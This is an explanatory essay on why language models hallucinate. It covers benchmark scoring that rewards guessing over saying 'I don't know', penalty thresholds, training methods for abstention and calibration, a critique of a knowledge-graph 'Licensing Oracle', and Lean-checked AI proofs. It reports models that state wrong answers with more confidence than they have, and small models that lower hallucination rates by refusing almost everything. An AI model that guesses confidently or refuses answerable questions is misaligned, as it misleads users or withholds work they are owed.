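Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations after pretraining largely on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while abstaining gives it none. On any question with a right answer, however unsure the model is, guessing can earn a higher expected score than abstaining, because at least one of the possible answers must have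 some chance of being right.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks that feature on popular leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations earns 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a programming test, gives the same score to a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty.

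Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can unintentionally select for guessing. This selection effect is plausible, but the survey of benchmarks shows only what the tests reward and doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing they caused.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose best answer has a probability p of being right can then expect:

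expected score = p − (1 − p)L

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means that p(1 + L) must be greater than L. The threshold is therefore:

t = L / (1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A model should then answer only when the probability it assigns to being correct is above 3/4. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60 percent, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 percent, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90 percent. Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, which puts the threshold at zero.

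A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Subtracting t (here 0.75) from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores under the penalty scheme.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. The researchers acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. A model could do well under open rubrics and still misjudge how much caution an ordinary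 question needs.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They tested two OpenAI models on the questions as written, then again with a note that only right answers count and the model should make its best guess. (The first two rows differ somewhat from the figures OpenAI had published earlier, which came from another run.)

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
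|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions as written, o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would score higher with any penalty above about 0.08 points per error. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy.

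The last row also suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it attempted another 62 percent of the questions, but the share of all questions it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. If the instruction hardly affected its other answers, about 9 percent of the extra answers were right, compared with 43 percent of the answers it gave without being told to guess. If its refusals had been unrelated to what it knew, the two figures would have been about equal.

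GPT-5-mini still answered too often by most standards. It got 43 percent of the questions it answered right, so its score would be negative if each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost just 1.

### Four models told the stakes

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and replies "I don't know" if they disagree. The published scores imply the following results when the question stated no scoring rule:

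| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard blocked more wrong answers than right ones in every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. Like semantic entropy, it also missed errors that a model repeats. Claude Opus 4.5 gave consistent but wrong answers to a fifth of the questions.

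Stating a penalty of 1 point, without any safeguard or retraining, raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for the other two models. With one exception, the models declined to answer more often each time the stated threshold rose. This is evidence against the idea that a model can respond to a question in only one way.

But the models did not become cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions told it to answer only when it was more than 75 percent confident. The models responded to the rule, but they overestimated how often they were right.

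Kalai and colleagues report that, with open rubrics, the safeguard helps at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That result shows that a model given the scoring rules can use its second answer in whichever way scores best, but it doesn't show that abstaining doesn't lower accuracy.

### Training a model to decline

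In 2023, Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced R-Tuning, an early method for training a model to express uncertainty. They gave a model questions with known answers and checked its replies. They added a statement of certainty to the examples it got right and a statement of uncertainty to those it got wrong, then trained the model on the result. The trained model was better at recognizing which questions it could not answer, including questions from tasks it had not trained on. They concluded that declining to answer is a general skill.

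The labels in such a method are rough, because they count a lucky guess as knowledge and a wrong answer about a fact the model knows as ignorance. They also describe the model before the training, and that training may change what the model can recall.

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to answer when it should say "I don't know". If a human writer supplies an answer the model doesn't have stored, the example trains the model to state something its own knowledge doesn't support. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions drawn from Wikidata, varying the share it couldn't already answer. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early prevented most of these additional mistakes, and so did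 replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know".

Those experiments used a model that is now several generations old and trained it on supplied answers. In training on rewards, the model instead produces its own answers and a program scores them. In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

Suppose a model is asked for a stranger's birthday four times and gives three wrong dates and one "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong scoring, all four replies earn zero, so the model learns nothing. If one of the dates is right by luck, it learns to guess. If each wrong date instead loses 1 point, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0. The refusal scores above the average of −0.75, so it becomes more probable. This works only if the model already declines sometimes, which is one reason to teach it some refusals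 by example first.

*TruthRL*, a 2025 paper by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, used these rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer). Its models hallucinated less than models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. A model that replaces a false date with "I don't know" has changed what it asserts, contrary to Ackermann and Emanuilov's prediction that rewards can change only the style of a model's output.

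### Calibration after post-training

Post-training can also make a model's probabilities a less reliable signal of whether its answers are correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's performance on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, before and after post-training. The average gap between the probabilities it gave to the answer options and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

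Right-or-wrong rewards would hide a model's doubt even if the training contained no mistakes. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes option A right with a probability of 60 percent and option B with 40 percent. Next-token prediction trains the model to give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But a model that draws its answer from those probabilities is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, whereas always choosing A is right 60 percent of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1, which removes any sign of doubt from the output probabilities. The hidden states may still encode it.

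Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward in 2025 that keeps the doubt visible. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1, along with its answer and receives:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

The reward is correctness, scored as 1 or 0, minus the squared difference between correctness and the model's stated confidence q. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when q equals p. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 with a stated confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 with a stated confidence of 1. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this training made stated confidence much more accurate without reducing the number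 of right answers, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made stated confidence less accurate.

Well-calibrated confidence is useful only if someone acts on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong can have a perfect calibration score if it always states zero confidence. Software could solve this by replacing any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold with "I don't know".

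This kind of calibration differs from the kind used in the lower bounds on error for facts seen once. A model that declines to give strangers' birthdays is no longer calibrated in the sense those bounds use, but it can still judge accurately how likely it is to be right.

### Knowledge of ignorance or one more pattern

GPT-5-mini's refusals were related to what it could answer correctly, but that doesn't establish what triggered them. It may have learned to refuse questions with features that usually accompany wrong answers, such as long foreign names or precise dates. Transfer to new tasks, as in R-Tuning, is better evidence that a model isn't just relying on such features, though some of them could be the same across tasks.

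A cleaner experiment would keep the questions the same and vary only what the model has learned. Researchers could take two copies of a base model and teach each about a different set of invented people, with names drawn from the same list. They would then train both copies, with questions about a further set of people, to answer when they had been taught about the person and decline when they had not. Finally, they would ask both copies about everyone in the two original sets.

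The two copies would receive identical questions, so they should decline the same ones if refusals depend on wording. One copy should answer where the other declines if refusals depend on what each has stored, and a surface pattern in the questions could not produce that difference.

A harder version would teach each copy everything about a person except one detail, such as the university they attended. A model that answers whenever the name is familiar would make up a university, while one that detects whether it has that fact would decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy's papers suggests that many models would pass the easier test and do worse on this one.

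If a model passed both tests, Ackermann and Emanuilov could still call its success a pattern. But the pattern would depend on what the model's own memory contains, and they would need to explain what more there is to knowing one's own ignorance. Whatever they named would make no difference to someone relying on the answers.

### How often current models guess

The best recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in 2025. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and are hard enough that only an expert should know the answer (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One asks which type of error JavaScript produces after a certain faulty command. Models work without tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the replies. The current version has 3,000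 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This is the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it guessed and was wrong. It is not the share of all questions, or of all answers, that are wrong. In November 2026, the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates from October of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's accuracy figures and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) make it possible to work out roughly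 what each model did with all the questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

According to Ackermann and Emanuilov, models like these "will always hallucinate when pattern density is insufficient". Argon failed to answer about half of the questions correctly, but in 96 percent of those cases it gave no wrong answer. All these models are almost certainly transformers, though their developers publish few details. If the architecture determined the outcome, their rates should be similar, but the highest is about fifteen times the lowest.

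Rates also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra had. These changes look like the result of training choices, although outsiders can't tell which ones.

The figures support a weaker form of the continuation view, in which rewards reduce hallucinations but never eliminate them. Even Argon answered about 60 of the 3,000 questions incorrectly. The test also makes abstention easier, because the model is told to be cautious and the questions are short, with one right answer each. A user who requests a biography gives no such instruction, and the model would have to decide whether to abstain on each detail separately.

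The rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported in September that Argon's rate was 15 percent on the previous version of the test. The firm then removed some questions, added others and revised those that were ambiguous or mistaken. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51 to 50 percent, but Argon's fell to 4 percent. Some of the Argon answers previously counted as hallucinations may have been reasonable responses to flawed questions.

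One prominent scoreboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now discourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. It gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to avoiding hallucinations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With these weights, a model with Carbon's results would raise its score by answering one more question only if its answer were more than about 58 percent likely to be right. But the questions don't state this threshold, so the index is not an open rubric.

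### The cost of refusing too much

A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, in a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. A model with little knowledge can still avoid errors by abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues note that this may even be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in that language, while one with some ability has to assess each question separately.

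The net score doesn't fully prevent this. When Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025, only three gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. A low rate doesn't guarantee trustworthy answers either. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26 percent, but it answered 16 percent of the questions correctly. That implies it answered about 22 percent incorrectly, so its answers were wrong more often than right.

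Abstaining prevents some right answers as well as wrong ones. By declining most of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini avoided about 2,400 wrong answers and gave up about 250 right ones. That is a good trade for someone looking up a drug dose, but not for someone who wants suggestions to check. Claude Opus 4.5 gave up more right answers for each error it avoided. It declined only about a third of the questions, yet its accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors would not be penalized.

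The penalty formula can also help users choose among current models. On the AA-Omniscience results, Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest of the three if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the reward for a right one. Carbon scores highest when the penalty is between about 0.6 and four times the reward. Above that, Argon scores highest because its extra caution makes up for the right answers it doesn't give.

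These drawbacks apply when nobody looks for the answer after the model refuses. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with tools, because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a search engine or database. An unnecessary refusal then adds only a few seconds and a little expense, while a confident guess may mean that nobody looks up the answer.

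## External checks: databases, search and proof checkers

A refusal is more useful if something else can then find the answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov go further and argue that only an outside system can stop a transformer from hallucinating. They built such a system and tested it in a November 2025 paper, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025). Their December paper uses the results as its main experimental evidence that rewards cannot cure hallucination.

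### The Licensing Oracle

The oracle checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. The system handles each question as follows:

1. It looks up the part of the graph around the subject of the question, up to three links away, and adds it to the prompt.
2. A language model writes an answer.
3. A smaller program picks out the claims in the answer and turns each into a triple. "Colorado River is 2334 km long" becomes (Colorado River, length, 2334000), with the length in metres.
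4. If any triple is missing from the graph, the system discards the answer and replies "I don't know".
5. It does the same if a triple breaks one of seven rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
6. Otherwise, the user sees the answer.

For the main test, Ackermann and Emanuilov generated 17,726 questions about rivers in the United States. The graph held 118,047 triples, mostly from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They also tried 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which. The results for rivers were:

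| System | Questions scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the answers | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieved text | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Graph retrieval with the oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

With the oracle, the system also got 89.0 percent of the philosophy questions right. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it gave no false answers in either domain and that all of its refusals were appropriate (a perfect "abstention precision"). For the Gemma model fine-tuned to abstain, 56.7 percent of refusals were appropriate.

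The gain in accuracy came from retrieval. Gemini's accuracy rose from 50.1 to 89.5 percent when software added five relevant passages to each question. The system with the oracle was no more accurate, because the oracle can only turn wrong answers into refusals.

The absence of false answers follows from the definitions, so it isn't evidence about the language model's accuracy. The system shows an answer only if the graph contains all its claims, and an answer counts as false only if the graph doesn't support it. If we replaced the language model with a program that made up river lengths at random, the system would still give no false answers, although it would refuse nearly every question.

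In the December paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov explain perfect abstention precision as meaning that every answer the oracle permitted was correct. But abstention precision measures whether refusals were appropriate, so a system that refuses one unanswerable question and gets the other 999 wrong has a perfect score. The score is also doubtful as a measure of refusals. Their system failed to answer about 1,800 of the 16,626 questions correctly, and if it gave no false answers, it must have refused them all. The graph probably contained many of the answers, since the questions were about the kind of facts it records. These refusals seem to count as appropriate because the model's own claim was missing from the graph, even if the right answer was there.

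The result for fine-tuning is weak too. Ackermann and Emanuilov call a refusal precision of 56.7 percent barely better than chance, which they put at 50 percent. But refusing at random would give a precision equal to the share of questions that deserved a refusal, which they don't report. They also put random guessing at 20 percent accuracy, and both fine-tuned models scored below 10 percent, even though they had trained one of them on the entire dataset, apparently including the test questions. This suggests a fault in the training or the scoring rather than a limit on what training can do.

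The paper acknowledges several other weaknesses. The experiment ran each condition only once. A language model filled in about 15 percent of the graph's attributes, so the oracle was partly checking one model's claims against another's guesses. The paper assumes that the program in step 3 never misreads a claim. The oracle also rejected only half of the claims that broke its rules, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee against falsehood.

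Rules can also block true claims. Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of a rule that one philosopher can influence another only if their lifespans overlap. This rule would block the false claim that Galileo influenced Aristotle, but it would also block the true claim that Aristotle influenced Thomas Aquinas, who lived about 1,500 years after him.

The December paper's most serious gap in its dispute with OpenAI is that it never varied the rewards. It taught Gemma to abstain by training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced its wrong answers, yet it concludes that hallucination persists "even when incentives encourage abstention". *TruthRL* did vary the rewards, and its models hallucinated less.

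The oracle closely resembles an imaginary program that answers from a fixed database and declines everything else. Kalai and colleagues used that program to show that hallucinations are avoidable. Ackermann and Emanuilov use the same device to argue that a transformer cannot avoid them by itself, but one method's success doesn't show that others must fail. The oracle could still be valuable where a complete and trusted record exists, such as a hospital's list of approved doses. It can't confirm anything the record leaves out, combine several facts into a new one, or ask which Colorado River the user means.

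### Retrieval and search

Most products retrieve text but don't filter the answer this way. In the river test, a program turned the question and every passage into embeddings and picked the five passages closest to the question. Web search similarly picks pages from the internet. Either way, a fact that was rare or absent in training is now in the prompt, where attention can copy it. The lower bounds on error for facts seen once therefore don't apply when the software has found the answer.

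Gemini still got 10.5 percent of the river questions wrong, even with a collection of text made for that subject. Ackermann and Emanuilov also cite a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases, although the industry had advertised such systems as "hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. They tested the tools in 2024, so the figures probably overstate the error rate of current products.

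A retrieved answer can go wrong because the search returns the wrong text, the model misuses the text, or the text is false. These risks add up even when each is small. If the search succeeds 95 percent of the time, the model uses the passage correctly 97 percent of the time, and 98 percent of the passages are true (invented figures), only about 90 percent of the answers will come from correct use of a relevant, true passage.

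Misuse of the retrieved text is the most revealing failure, because the model contradicts an answer in its prompt. *ReDeEP*, a 2025 paper by Zhongxiang Sun and colleagues, found that in such errors the transformer's feed-forward parts contributed too much stored knowledge, while the attention heads that copy from the retrieved text contributed too little. Each layer adds both contributions to the same sum, so a strong stored association can outweigh the retrieved text. The risk is greatest for facts common in the training data, such as the name of a famous company's former chief executive.

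Even a model that read every passage perfectly would be no more accurate than its sources. If the top search result repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a faithful summary repeats it too. Next-token training rewards a model for recognizing what kind of writer produced a text, and a model could use that skill to discount careless pages. But it would then be judging the truth of its sources, which retrieval was supposed to make unnecessary. With a curated database, the people who compile it make that judgment instead.

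Neither a database nor a search engine can supply a truth that nobody has recorded. A proof checker can confirm one.

### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It needs no list of correct answers, so it can check the proof of a new theorem.

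In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced the results, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking for the average result.

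A unique game consists of variables that each take one of k labels, and constraints that each link two variables. Once one of the two has a label, the constraint allows exactly one label for the other. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and counting starts again at 0 after 2. The constraints might be:

y = x + 1, z = y + 1, x = z + 2

The three constraints can't all hold, because following them around the loop gives x = x + 4, which is the same as x = x + 1 and therefore impossible. Any two of them can hold together.

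It is easy to find out whether a game can satisfy all its constraints. We try each label for one variable and follow the constraints from there to the others. The difficulty begins when a few constraints have to fail, because we don't know which ones to ignore. The conjecture states that for every ε above zero, however small, there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to tell these two kinds of game apart:

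- games where some labelling satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints
- games where no labelling satisfies more than a share ε

When ε is 0.01, even telling 99 percent from 1 percent is hard. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a huge class of problems that most experts believe have none. The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimization problems, it is also NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations.

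Proving it requires converting a problem known to be hard into a unique game, so that solvable instances become games of the first kind and unsolvable instances become games of the second kind. Such conversions usually use a code to write each label in a long, redundant form, so that a few random checks will expose an inconsistent labelling.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, read the AI's version the evening it came out. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the two codes she would have expected. She found it so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it, and many of its citations seemed irrelevant. Aaronson added that hardly anyone had understood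 any of the new proofs yet, but that this one came with a Lean certificate.

The model can't have copied the proof from its training text. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture at MIT, first heard rumours of OpenAI's result on September 11. He had worked on related questions for seven years, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Three days after hearing the rumours, he and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. The strongest human result was weaker than the model's and became public only after the rumours had started.

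The model also could not have relied on what most writers believed. The training text must have mentioned the conjecture many times, but as an open question, and Aaronson recalls that many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted it. Another October result, on which quantum operations a computer can carry out with the right source of advice, was the opposite of what Aaronson and most others had expected.

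The clearest case came in November and concerns ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps by the school method, and ω is the lowest exponent that any method can approach. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that over the decades he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω is 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. A system that could only repeat the most common assertion in its training text would have been more likely to output 2.

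### Training on answers that a program can check

Checkers also change how models learn. In training on verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts at a problem, which a program has checked, instead of from other people's text. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes attempt y, and let r(y) be 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of P(y) r(y) over all attempts. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model's parameters in this direction:

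gradient of the expected reward = sum of P(y) r(y) × (gradient of ln P(y)) over all attempts y

−ln P(y) is the model's total loss on the text y, so each correct attempt has the same effect as an ordinary training text, and each wrong one has no effect. This amounts to next-token prediction on the model's own writing after a program has removed everything false, so truth now affects which texts the model trains on, although the loss still has no term for it.

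Training a model on its own proofs that pass a checker can move it away from the habits of the people it learned from. Suppose that 90 percent of writers use method A on a certain kind of problem, which works 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent use method B, which works 30 percent of the time. A model that copies these habits succeeds in 3.9 percent of its attempts. Method B accounts for 77 percent of those successes, so a model trained to match them will choose B 77 percent of the time. Its success rate then rises to about 23 percent, although nobody has shown it a new proof. A second round would raise its use of B to 99 percent.

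A model that always fails gets no training signal, so OpenAI's early experiments with formal proofs used a curriculum of statements of varying difficulty, in which success on the easier ones would lead to harder ones. Lean suits this kind of training because nobody has to write solutions. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) compared the approach to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. Lean can also identify the first step that fails, which gives the model more information than a verdict on the whole proof would.

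OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model behind the October results, so it is unknown how much of the model's ability came from such rewards. But the gradient above shows that they change which text a model learns to reproduce, not only the style.

### Whether the model or the checker supplies the truth

Supporters of the continuation view can reply that the model only proposes text and that truth comes from the checker. They are partly right. Lean would reject a false theorem even from a program that wrote random symbols, and the oracle would reject a false river length even from a program that made up lengths. The model also does write false proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 42 percent of the October results had a complete Lean certificate. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others.

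However, Lean differs from the oracle in where the answers come from. Every fact the oracle accepted was already in the knowledge graph, and the system had even put the relevant ones in the prompt. Lean contained no proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so someone or something had to find one, and a checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs gives very little help with that.

A proof checker that picks one of N candidates supplies at most log2 N bits of information. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, which is enough for at most 2,000 attempts at a 10,000-token proof. Picking the correct one out of 2,000 supplies about 11 bits. But even if the proof required only 100 either-or decisions, a random search would need about 10^30 attempts to get them all right, so nearly all the good decisions must have come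 from the model.

This estimate assumes that the model submits only complete proofs to the checker. If the model can run Lean after every step, each check can supply up to one more bit, and thousands of checks could provide a lot of guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most results came from one prompt to a single agent, but that doesn't establish how often the agent used a checker.

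An earlier result avoids this uncertainty. In July 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. One of its developers wrote, in a post copied into the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), that the model had used no retrieval or tools. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, for which it had no valid proof, and Scientific American interviewed two of the developers about why this was a major step toward solving hallucination, though one refusal is a small sample. Because the model had no checker attached, any influence that a checker had on its five valid proofs must have come through training, which is the route that Ackermann and Emanuilov rule out.

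The October release could provide a much larger sample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved 372 in whole or in part. If it mostly reported failure on the rest, it could distinguish its valid proofs from its invalid ones. If it mostly wrote convincing false proofs that a checker or a person then rejected, that would be some evidence for the continuation view. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, all of them successes, so outsiders can't yet tell which happened.

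The evidence so far suggests that the model finds the truths and the checker certifies them. People's proofs need checking too, since mathematicians sometimes publish false proofs and rely on colleagues to catch them. People now also depend on the checker for the largest new proofs. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis made with Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) notes that many AI-powered proofs are too big for humans to digest.

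### Facts that no proof can settle

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A proof's validity depends only on its symbols and the rules for combining them, so a very strict kind of coherence is enough to establish it. Ackermann and Emanuilov could accept every theorem of 2026 and reply that a coherence engine should do well in the one subject where coherence guarantees truth. They would then have to narrow their claim that nothing in a transformer's training permits it to track truth, so that it covers only facts about the world.

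Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that a formal statement expresses the question people were asking, because Lean shows only that the statement follows from the axioms. Nobody had yet done this for the new results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release. The task can be small. The formal statement of one result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake.

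Outside mathematics, the main difficulty is establishing the premises. No axioms imply a stranger's birthday or the length of the Colorado River. A proof shows only that a conclusion is true if its premises are, so someone has to measure the river first.

Being good at proofs could still help a model answer questions whose answers follow from facts it has learned. A model that has learned to check each step of an argument may be more likely to compare Aristotle's and Galileo's dates before answering a question about what one taught the other.

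The habit of holding back doesn't seem to carry over automatically, so a model that can help prove a new theorem may still make up an answer about a detail of tax law. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists among the results of September 2026 a new bound on the gaps between prime numbers that GPT-6 Astra helped establish and that comes with a Lean formalization. On AA-Omniscience, the same model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on about half of the questions it didn't get right.

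Developers can also train models on factual questions with verifiable rewards, but the checker is then an answer key, which covers only what people have already recorded. Rewards based on the key can teach a model when to abstain, but not the facts that the key leaves out.

Some checks test a model's output against the world. A forecast turns out right or wrong, a program runs or crashes, and a laboratory test shows whether a predicted molecule binds to its target. A model trained on these results would learn from events that nobody had yet described, which it can't do from text alone. But apart from running programs, these checks are slow and expensive. A clinical trial may take years to settle one claim, while a computer can check many short proofs in a minute.
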